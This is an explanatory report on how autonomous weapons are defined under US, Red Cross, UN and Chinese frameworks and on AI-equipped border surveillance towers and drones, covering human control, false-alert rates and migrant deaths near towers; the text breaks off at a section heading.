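# Autonomous drones and AI border surveillance: proportionality, human control and oversight of military use

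## Drones, border sensors and what makes a weapon autonomous

Armed forces and border agencies both use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect, classify and follow people and vehicles. Some weapons can also strike a target without further human action. At militarised borders, the sensor that reports a crossing may also direct a weapon. Laws and policies for these systems rest on four disputed ideas: autonomy, or how much a machine does by itself; proportionality, or how much harm or intrusion an aim can justify; human control; and responsibility when something goes wrong. Autonomy comes first because governments subject systems labelled autonomous weapons to checks that may never apply to a camera or a planning program.

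### Drones, towers and targeting software

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft that a person flies from a distance over a radio or satellite link. Some carry only cameras and others carry missiles or bombs. The small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine often carry an explosive charge, and the pilot steers them into the target using video from a nose camera. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war there, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

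A loitering munition waits over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself in striking it. An interceptor drone hunts other drones and rams them or explodes beside them. Armies want interceptors because missiles cost too much to use against large numbers of cheap drones. In October 2025, by CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" in a memorandum of 5 November 2026. In it, he instructed officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Interceptors, guns, missiles and jammers are all effectors, the parts of a military system that act on a target.

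A sensor tower is a mast with cameras, radar or heat sensors, and it carries no weapon. Its software labels moving shapes as people, vehicles or animals and sends their positions to an operator or a patrol.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, priorities or plans to a person who formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting system that the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in surveillance drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports sent through a chatbot, and tracks whose drone is where.

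### The steps of targeting

Military staffs break an attack into steps, often called the kill chain. One common version is find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. Suppose a Ukrainian unit is looking for supply trucks behind the Russian line. It uses surveillance drones, satellites and microphones to find one, and software merges their reports on a single map. A recognition program helps identify the truck by marking a shape in the video as one; CSIS describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. Software can also track the truck as it moves by following the shape from one video frame to the next.

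The decision to strike normally stays with a person. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone: a pilot for each aircraft, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides whether to strike. The strike can be partly automatic, since some drones steer themselves over the last stretch after losing their pilot's signal. Assessment of what the strike hit uses the same cameras and software as the search. AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the war in Iran as an example.

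It is uncertain whether any drone yet performs the whole chain alone. The leading candidate is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security cites reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent. It first states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. Neither publication describes a particular strike in which an outside observer confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

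Militaries want to automate the decision largely because a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to fly, navigate, find its target and fire. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut that link. Militaries also want to put fewer people at risk. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS cites the rescue in arguing for moving people back from the front and machines towards it.

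### The Pentagon's definitions

Much of the debate takes its terms from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the original directive, describes the revision as the first major update.

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can select targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but also defined an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference.

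An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without its operator doing anything. It is designed to let the operator "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions.

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may acquire and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. The category also includes some "fire and forget" missiles that lock onto their target after launch, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected target will be in the missile's view when its seeker switches on.

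A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of target or a model of tank or aircraft. An operator is therefore using a weapon semi-autonomously when launching it at "the column on the northern road", but not when launching it at "any tank of this model".

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that has the software to select and engage targets alone, but is under orders that forbid its use, seems to meet both definitions. The directive partly deals with this overlap by treating a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous during approval, but that rule also depends on how the military intends the weapon to function.

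The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently published no new text by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

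### Broader and narrower definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, uses a similarly worded definition that covers more weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, it attacks when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat, speed or radar signature of a military vehicle. The technology can be crude and need not involve AI. The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in weapons that shoot down incoming missiles.

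In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon cannot know beforehand whom or what it will hit, or the exact time and place. It wants binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It also concedes that militaries are already fairly cautious with these weapons, except for mines. They generally aim them at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly keep them away from civilians, and almost always have an operator watching who can step in.

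The ICRC and the Congressional Research Service appear to disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet because the ICRC's category is broader and includes even landmines. The ICRC treats the use of autonomous weapons in war as an established fact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, describes "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as not yet in widespread development. It uses the term for a special class of weapon that identifies a target with sensors and algorithms and then destroys it.

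Governments have sought common wording on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they decide by consensus. For a time, the draft described these weapons by two functions, "select and engage". A few delegations insisted on adding "identify", which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* ranked among the week's most debated issues. The word was back in the text by January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Requiring a third function can narrow the category, since a pressure mine, for example, reacts to weight and arguably identifies nothing.

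The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that can perform all three functions without operator intervention. A weapon still belongs to this category even if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance or could use it only to destroy objects.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Before the adoption, its chair read out an understanding of the definition, which is recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole text and that the weapon's design purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to take these into account but had not adopted them. The definition covers a weapon that selects individual targets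 from within a class, but not one used against a particular group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. This closely matches the Pentagon's glossary on target groups but differs from it on intention, because under the chair's reading a weapon remains in the category even when there is an order not to use the capability.

The ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled" that August and warned states against narrowing it. Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate stated for the record Turkey's understanding that the definition is descriptive and can be revised later, and that the agreed text allows autonomous functions within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand.

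China's position is much narrower. In a working paper, CCW GGE (2022), it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and to regulate "acceptable" ones so that they stay secure, reliable and manageable. Lawfare lists the five traits by which China had earlier characterised lethal autonomous weapons:

- a lethal payload;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
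- indiscriminate effect, in that it kills whatever the conditions or targets;
- evolution, in that it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the 2022 version of China's list as cumulative, so that a weapon must have every trait before the ban applies. A weapon with an off switch would therefore be allowed. Probably no army would want a weapon it could neither stop nor aim, so the ban would barely restrict the states that support it. Lawfare draws the same inference and suggests that a symbolic ban could lend legitimacy to every weapon outside it. China's second tier would still regulate those weapons, but how strictly depends on the meaning of terms such as "manageable".

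### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and campaigners more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. A human is *in* the loop when the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. A human is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of* the loop when the weapon needs no human involvement after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches the three phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

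These phrases match the Pentagon's categories only roughly. "On the loop" sounds like a midpoint between human control and autonomy, but the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Different people can also use different phrases for the same product. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

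US policy does not require a human in the loop, and Directive 3000.09 never uses the phrase. The Pentagon instead requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that applies in every context. According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can exercise much of that judgment before launch.

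The same agency states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security says that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both can be true, because the directive requires senior officials to approve such weapons but does not ban them, and no public report shows that they have approved one.

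Many states and campaigners prefer a standard called meaningful human control, which requires a person to have enough knowledge, time and power to govern each use of force. The American standard gives commanders more freedom to decide early and leave the rest to the machine.

### Five systems under four definitions

The definitions agree more often than you would expect from the debate about them. The table applies the definitions, as interpreted above, to five systems.

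| System | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross | UN expert group | China's "unacceptable" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes its approach after jamming | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous if a person chose the target | No |
| Loitering munition seeking radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | No |
| Software that drafts a target list | Outside, unless part of a weapon system | Outside | Depends on its link to a weapon | No |
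| Surveillance tower | Outside | Outside | Outside | No |
| Sensor that triggers another country's interceptor | Foreign interceptor outside | Autonomous if no person intervenes | Probably autonomous, taken as a whole | No |

If a drone's link is jammed after its pilot has picked out a vehicle, the onboard camera can guide it over the last few hundred metres. The Pentagon regards this as terminal guidance onto a selected target, and the ICRC likewise holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, is harder to classify. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, but the drones could also identify and prioritise targets by computer vision and adjust course after losing the signal. If such a drone loses sight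 of the aircraft its pilot chose and switches to the one parked beside it, whether it acted autonomously depends on whether the pilot chose one aircraft or the whole row.

Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking munition in service since the early 1990s, detects the emissions of enemy radars and attacks them. "Enemy radars" is a class of targets rather than a specific target group, so the Harpy counts as autonomous under both the Pentagon's definition and the UN chair's reading. Just Security calls it only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. China's criteria exclude it because it attacks only radar emitters, rather than killing regardless of target, and does not rewrite its own functions in flight.

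Another case shows how hard it can be to classify a weapon after it has been used. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strike missions. The missing data link does not settle the question, because it is consistent with both a drone selecting its own targets and a drone completing an attack that someone had already ordered.

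The directive's terms conflict on whether it covers software that drafts target lists. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. But its own glossary counts weapons that cue potential targets to operators as semi-autonomous weapons. The same function therefore falls under the directive when engineers build it into a drone's controls, but may fall outside when it runs on a server at headquarters. The glossary also defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", which is close to what a program that drafts a target list does. The Pentagon would presumably answer that selection happens when an officer approves an entry. The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its definition and addresses them in a separate paper.

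No definition treats the surveillance tower as a weapon, because it carries none. If it had a gun that fired based on the tower's own detections, every definition except China's would probably cover it. A jammer could also bring the tower under the directive, which covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force.

Cross-border sensors are the hardest to classify. Suppose one country's radar detects an incoming drone and a neighbour's interceptor launches on that signal alone. Under the ICRC's definition, the radar and interceptor together are an autonomous weapon, because sensor data triggers the force without human intervention. The December draft's phrase "functionally integrated combination" supports the same reading, and it does not require a single owner. From each state's own perspective, though, the first runs an unarmed radar and the second runs an air-defence weapon that responds to a warning.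 Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department, so if an American radar fed a foreign interceptor, the directive might cover neither. Which state's legal duties apply is a separate question for the law on the use of force at borders.

### Whether the definition should reach the software

Two proposals for the overdue revision of the directive start from these difficulties. The more modest one, from Just Security, would keep the framework and tighten its terms. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning and that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Contractors also choose whichever description will help them make the sale.

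One of its requests concerns target groups. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, and whether the commander who approved the first target is responsible if the drones break the law of war in doing so.

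Just Security somewhat overstates the directive's vagueness. It suggests that the directive's examples "could" exclude broad categories such as any armoured vehicle, but the glossary already excludes general classes outright. The scattered formation is still a real gap, because the directive doesn't specify how long a group of vehicles still counts as one. The UN chair's reading suggests that the drones are selecting targets once the tanks disperse, because they must decide which vehicles were in the formation the commander determined.

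Its other request concerns what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI programs plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and suggest courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds that such programs do not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories.

CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as "the software that commands one". It reasons that the existing test already concerns the human's role in targeting, whatever the system is made of. If a program fuses the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and determines when to strike, the lethal decision happens in that program, so a policy that covers only the drone covers the wrong component. CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner and build it faster, and it regards the wider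 definition as part of doing so competently.

The proposed definition still requires the ability to engage targets without a person, so it would exclude software that only drafts a list for approval. Yet CSIS claims that it would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", a far broader category that could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Officials who tried to review everything in that category would have less time for the systems that pick targets.

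Leaving decision support out of the definitions altogether also has drawbacks. A program might rank 200 buildings as possible command posts for an officer who has time to examine only the top 20. The officer selects each target, so a missile that hits one is semi-autonomous under the directive. But the program determined which 180 buildings the officer never saw. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can also weaken the officer's review of the other 20. A border tower can have a similar influence if it labels a distant figure "armed" or "unarmed" and sends that label with the track to a unit that can shoot. Neither the ranking program nor the tower is a weapon under the main definitions, although both affect who gets hit.

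These labels also matter in contracts. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Directive 3000.09 has no category called "fully autonomous weapon", so a company and a ministry could sign a clause barring use in such weapons and later disagree about whether it covers targeting software.

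### Two bodies of law and three moments of oversight

The law still applies to a system that falls outside the weapons definitions. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, protects civilians and limits how force is used in war. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. These rules bind the attacker whether a person or a computer identified the target. Human rights law sets out states' obligations to people under their control and governs policing, including at borders. Here, proportionality instead means that a state may use no more force or intrusion than a legitimate aim requires. The ICRC's 2025 paper covers only international humanitarian law and excludes the use of autonomous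 weapons in law enforcement, so much of what happens at a border is outside its scope.

States can check these systems before, during and after use. Before use, they test them and carry out a legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review for new weapons, so it matters whether a program or a tower counts as a weapon. During use, states rely on a person who can refuse, delay or stop an action. After use, investigators, courts and auditors try to establish what happened, and they need records of what the software displayed and how the operator responded.

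## How AI finds and follows people at a border

Surveillance towers fall outside the weapons definitions, but their software influences which people a patrol looks for. The United States has a large, well-documented network of them. The US Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), made AI-equipped towers a formal programme in 2020 and plans to have about 2,300 by 2034. In November 2026 it also asked companies about drones that would take off when a tower raises an alert.

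### From a radar echo to a patrol

A surveillance tower usually searches with radar first because radar can scan a wide area in darkness and detect anything that moves. Radar gives an object's position and speed but little information about what it is, so the tower then points a camera at it. An optical camera needs light. A thermal camera records heat, so a person stands out against cool ground at night, but the contrast fades when the ground is about as warm as a body, as it can be in a desert summer.

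An algorithm then classifies the image. Anduril's Sentry tower labels it as a human, animal or vehicle, according to Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security*. These labels don't indicate whether someone is crossing unlawfully, and a rancher, a hiker and a migrant can look the same to a thermal camera.

Distance limits what the algorithm can identify. CBP's autonomous towers can identify people up to 1.5 miles away and vehicles beyond 2.5 miles, Defense Daily reports, while its integrated fixed towers, a separate type, reach 6.2 miles.

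The software next joins successive detections into a track, a record of where one object has gone. When a person walks out of one tower's view, software has to match that track to a new detection from another sensor. The matching can fail if a hill hides the person for ten minutes or a group splits up. Some towers do this matching with Lattice, Anduril's software for combining data from many sensors. CBP had planned its own system to merge the feeds, but the project stalled for lack of funding and the agency has since made it part of the tower programme.

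HigherGov's *CBP*, a public listing of the federal record for the programme, describes how the software then alerts agents through a web page and a mobile app, with sounds and visual signals, so that nobody needs to watch a screen. This saves a great deal of staff time, but agents may never learn of a person the software overlooks, whereas an agent watching raw video might notice them.

CBP's 2020 announcement, reproduced in Corridor News' *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*, gave agents "the opportunity to make the final determination" about what an object is and whether it poses a threat. In practice, agents often want a closer look first. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol* describes a tower in Arizona detecting movement, a dispatch centre alerting agents in the field, and the agents launching a small drone before deciding what to do. The drone's video can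 show whether people are there, what they are wearing, which way they are heading and whether they are armed. This account comes from a CBP veteran who now works for the drone maker Skydio. In Skydio's *How U.S. Border Patrol is improving safety with security drones*, a CBP official said the agency had about 500 small drones and about 2,000 trained operators.

### Who receives the data, and how long it lasts

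Border agents use many sources besides the towers. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* described the operations room at the Border Patrol's Tucson station in 2022, which received live feeds from hundreds of motion sensors, from cameras hidden in trees and from the drains under the border town of Nogales. The agency was testing an app to put all of these feeds on agents' phones. Soldiers sometimes supply images too. The U.S. Army's *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness* describes one case in which a military drone crew searched for two people whom agents on foot had failed to find.

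A single alert can therefore leave a radar track, images, video, a set of coordinates and a record of who received them. How long CBP keeps this data is less clear. The programme's three main performance requirements cover detection, availability and data transmission, and none sets a limit on storage. If CBP kept the data for a long time, it would have a history of the daily movements of people who live near a tower, but deleting it very quickly could erase the only footage showing whether a tower had detected someone who later died.

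US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wants to put a Sentry tower on a cliff in San Clemente, a California city of 62,000 people, mainly to look for boats carrying migrants. The site is 1.5 miles inland and overlooks most of the city, according to *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the tower. EFF estimates that the tower's camera could see as far as nine miles.

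### The American expansion

In July 2026 news outlets reported that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, would spend about $1 billion on autonomous towers. The figures come from the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published that June. The money comes from a 2025 budget law and will pay for upgrades to old towers and for new ones, which the law requires to have autonomous capabilities.

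GAO gives the current number of towers as 803 in some places and 830 in another. The lower figure fits GAO's total of 2,300, which includes 1,497 planned towers. Officials told GAO that the new towers will be long-range models in coastal and maritime areas. Reason, a libertarian magazine, instead described the plan as nearly tripling the towers along the Mexican border, where EFF had counted 585 by January 2026.

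The tower programme is expanding without an approved baseline, the document that normally fixes cost, schedule and performance goals for the department's large programmes. It has had none since its creation in 2022, which CBP blames on shifting budgets and instructions to buy particular towers. CBP officials have proposed a looser baseline that would let them change the number and type of towers as needs and funding change. GAO reported that the existing towers had met all three performance requirements, but that testing had not begun for future deployments. In October 2025 the department dissolved the office that oversaw its major purchases, then restored at least part of it in May 2026.

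Earlier border surveillance systems went badly. The government launched a network of border sensors in 1997, replaced it in 2004, and in 2011 cancelled a later "virtual fence" called SBInet. Dave Maass of EFF told Reason that the current strategy is the same one that has failed since the 1990s. That history should lower expectations, but the old software's failure is weak evidence about the new software because image recognition has improved enormously since 2011.

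### Drones that launch on an alert

The responder drones would also automate the first response to a sensor alert. Rahman (2026) reports in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* that the Border Patrol published a request for information on 6 November. It described drones that wait in docking stations and launch within five minutes of an alert from a tower or other sensor, with a goal of three minutes. Their software would detect and follow several targets by day or night, work out their positions, point the camera and send live video to agents. The drones would then fly back, land and recharge without help. The request only asks companies what they could supply, and CBP has not decided to buy any drones.

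These drones would carry cameras, so they are very different from the interceptors and loitering munitions that armies use. But agents now decide when to launch a drone, and under this proposal an alert could launch one automatically. A false alert, which now only makes an agent glance at a phone, would then send up a drone that might record several minutes of video of someone walking a dog.

### Surveillance from the air in Europe

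Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has flown an unarmed Heron drone from Malta over the central Mediterranean since 2021. The drone looks for boats, and Frontex passes the positions of those in distress to rescue centres in the region, including Libya's. Another agency therefore often picks up the people Frontex finds. At its land border with Turkey, Greece uses a system closer to the American one, in which cameras and radars along the Evros river send data to police command centres.

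Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics examined the Frontex flights in 2022 and found that the Libyan coast guard tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew for longer. They also found that the flights had no meaningful effect on the death rate at sea. Frontex maintains that its flights save lives and that it has a duty to report boats in distress. The correlation could partly reflect the weather, since calm seas suit smugglers, coast guards and aircraft. Still, this pattern would be expected if an alert from the air mainly helps whichever boat is nearest. Libyan crews take the people they intercept back to Libya.

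### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong in most of its alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a stretch of border has 20,000 moving objects a day, including deer, cattle, farm trucks and residents, and 100 of them are people crossing unlawfully. If the system flags 95% of the crossers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it produces 95 correct alerts and 398 false ones a day.

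It then raises 95 true alerts. But 2% of the other 19,900 objects is 398, so agents receive 493 alerts a day and only about one in five is right. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are unlawful crossers, *s* the share of crossers the system catches and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.005, so even a small *f* swamps the true alerts. The table compares this system with two variations, also invented.

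| Case | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crossers, 2% wrongly flagged | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| 100 crossers, 0.2% wrongly flagged | 95 | about 40 | 70% |
| 50 crossers, 2% wrongly flagged | about 48 | 399 | 11% |

Cutting the false flags to a tenth makes the alerts far more useful, although the system still misses five crossers a day. The last row is relevant to the United States now. When fewer people cross, a larger share of the alerts are false, even though the tower has not changed. The Border Patrol recorded 98,708 apprehensions on the whole south-west border in fiscal 2026, about 270 a day, so unlawful crossers are probably a small fraction of what moves in front of most towers.

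A border agency can tolerate the false alarms in the first row because an agent can correct them within minutes. The agent checks the picture and sees a cow, or drives out and finds a hiker. The hiker may resent the stop, and frequent stops would be a real burden on people who live near the border.

Using force in response to alerts removes that chance. Suppose a person checked each alert before a gun or an armed drone acted on it, and wrongly approved one false alert in 20. The first system would attack about 20 wrong targets a day, and the improved one about two a day, or more than 700 a year. A better system may also make the checker worse. When four alerts in five are false, the checker has good reason to look closely, or to dismiss them all when tired. Automation bias sets in when most alerts are right and there is less reason to look. Even a true alert means only that somebody has crossed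 a border, which does not by itself justify shooting them.

### What the agencies claim and what auditors could confirm

CBP argues that the towers save staff time. Its commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress that the "smart wall" of barriers and sensors "maximizes the use of our most valuable resource, which is our agents". In 2018 a Border Patrol agent estimated that with radar towers one agent could watch an area that might take 100 agents on foot, according to LexisNexis. The agency also argues that agents are safer when they know how many people are ahead and whether those people are armed. Officials told Context that the technology also helps agents find migrants in time to rescue them, and that smugglers are to blame for migrants' deaths.

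These claims are plausible, but the estimate about patrols covers only watching, and someone still has to drive to where an alert came from. GAO has found shortages of the specialists who monitor surveillance technology on the northern border and recommended that CBP draw up a plan to fill the gap.

Auditors have spent 15 years asking CBP to measure the benefits of its surveillance technology. GAO recommended in 2011 that the agency develop proper performance measures, and CBP agreed. GAO later told Congress that by 2014 CBP had identified benefits such as better awareness and agent safety but had not developed full measures for every technology.

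A further review in 2017 looked at the data that CBP did have, known as asset assists, in which agents record whether a tower, camera or sensor helped with an arrest. ExecutiveGov reported that the Border Patrol lacked sufficient guidance for checking that these entries were accurate. Even if they were, a tower on a busy route would collect many assists, including arrests that a patrol would have made anyway, and the entries would not count the people the tower missed. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2017) summarised the auditors' view that better tracking would help CBP measure what the systems contribute.

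The wider statistics on border security are still patchy. The law requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on 43 measures each year. Its 2023 report covered 40 of them, but 19 differed from the legal definitions in scope or calculation, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Six of GAO's earlier recommendations remain open.

About 150 of 500 tower cameras were out of order, according to an internal memo first reported by NBC and cited by Reason in October 2024. CBP officials have since told GAO that their older towers became more reliable after February 2025 because of spare parts and new radars, cameras and power supplies. Availability is easier to measure than detection accuracy, and GAO's assessment of the programme gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate, the two figures needed to replace the invented ones above.

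### Deaths within range of the towers

The best outside evidence on people the surveillance towers miss comes from records of where human remains were found. *MIT Technology Review* and the *Times of San Diego* spent 15 months comparing nearly 4,000 such locations recorded since 2015 with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 of the deaths, about a quarter, were within a tower's advertised range, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). More than 110 were near autonomous towers that Anduril built since 2021.

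O'Donnell and Guo (2026) recount in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that José Morales Bernal crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three towers. Landfill workers, not the Border Patrol, spotted him first. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

Agents and officials told the reporters that software had mistaken groups of people for cattle, towers had missed crossings, and alerts had gone unanswered because too few agents were available. These failures need different remedies. A better classifier would help distinguish people from cattle, but more alerts would make the shortage of agents worse.

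Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that a nearby death does not mean a tower missed anyone. The second point is correct, and "within range" can include places a tower cannot see. A tower with a range of 6.2 miles covers about 121 square miles, some 17 times the area of one with a range of 1.5 miles, and hills or brush may block its view of much of that area. In California, the reporters estimated that more than half of at least 138 sets of remains within range of a tower over four years were in places with a clear line of sight, according to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). This weakens terrain as an explanation but does not rule it out, because people may have walked through areas less visible than the places where they died, and a person lying under a bush is hard to see from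 anywhere.

The numbers also lack a comparison. CBP puts towers where people cross, which is also where people die, so many deaths would occur near towers even if the towers worked well. Judging how well the towers help rescue people would require knowing how many people they had saved and how many would have died without them. The investigation does undermine any assumption that people within range of a tower are safe.

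Its records are incomplete too. Texas has no statewide database of these deaths, so the reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for their files and got usable records from 14, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). A researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) found during fieldwork that many deaths near El Paso never enter the official count. The total of 1,050 is therefore more likely too low than too high.

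### Whether towers push people onto deadlier routes

Critics also say that towers cause deaths by driving people into harsher terrain. Sam Chambers of the University of Arizona has tested this claim in the Sonoran Desert (The Intercept, 2023). According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, his method uses geography software that models how terrain, weather and built structures affect movement, and he had earlier used it to study elk.

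Chambers, the geographer Geoffrey Boyce and colleagues applied it to one busy corridor in southern Arizona. They estimated the energy a person would need to cross each part of the landscape, then compared these estimates with changes in surveillance and the places where searchers had found remains. The locations of surveillance equipment, the routes people took and the places where they died were significantly correlated. The proposed explanation is that people walk further over rougher ground to stay out of sight, so they use more energy and water and are further from help when they collapse.

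However, the study covers only one corridor, and the Border Patrol did not place the towers at random. It may build them where traffic is already shifting, and fences, patrols and smugglers' choices change at the same time. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that deaths rose in New Mexico after Texas began its own crackdown, Operation Lone Star, which could shift migration routes even without towers. Not all the deaths happen in remote areas, either. In NNIRR's *A New Report Shows Skyrocketing Deaths in El Paso*, a researcher describes finding remains about 50 feet from a main road in Sunland Park, New Mexico, and says that people are increasingly dying within city limits.

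The displacement theory is also hard to reconcile with the newspaper investigation. If people die because they avoid the towers, deaths should cluster outside the towers' view, yet hundreds of people have died inside their advertised range. Both kinds of death could occur in different places or among different people, since a lost or exhausted walker may stop trying to hide. A stronger test would track deaths inside and outside each tower's field of view before and after its installation, and compare them with deaths on similar stretches of border that got no tower. Researchers would also need the towers' alert logs to tell a missed detection from an unanswered alert. CBP does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected the people who died.

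## Which law governs force at a militarised border

When no armed conflict exists, soldiers who use force at a border are doing police work, and human rights law limits them to the force police may use. Once a conflict exists, international humanitarian law governs the acts connected with it. The same sensor-triggered gun can therefore be lawful during a conflict and unlawful outside one.

### What changes when a conflict begins

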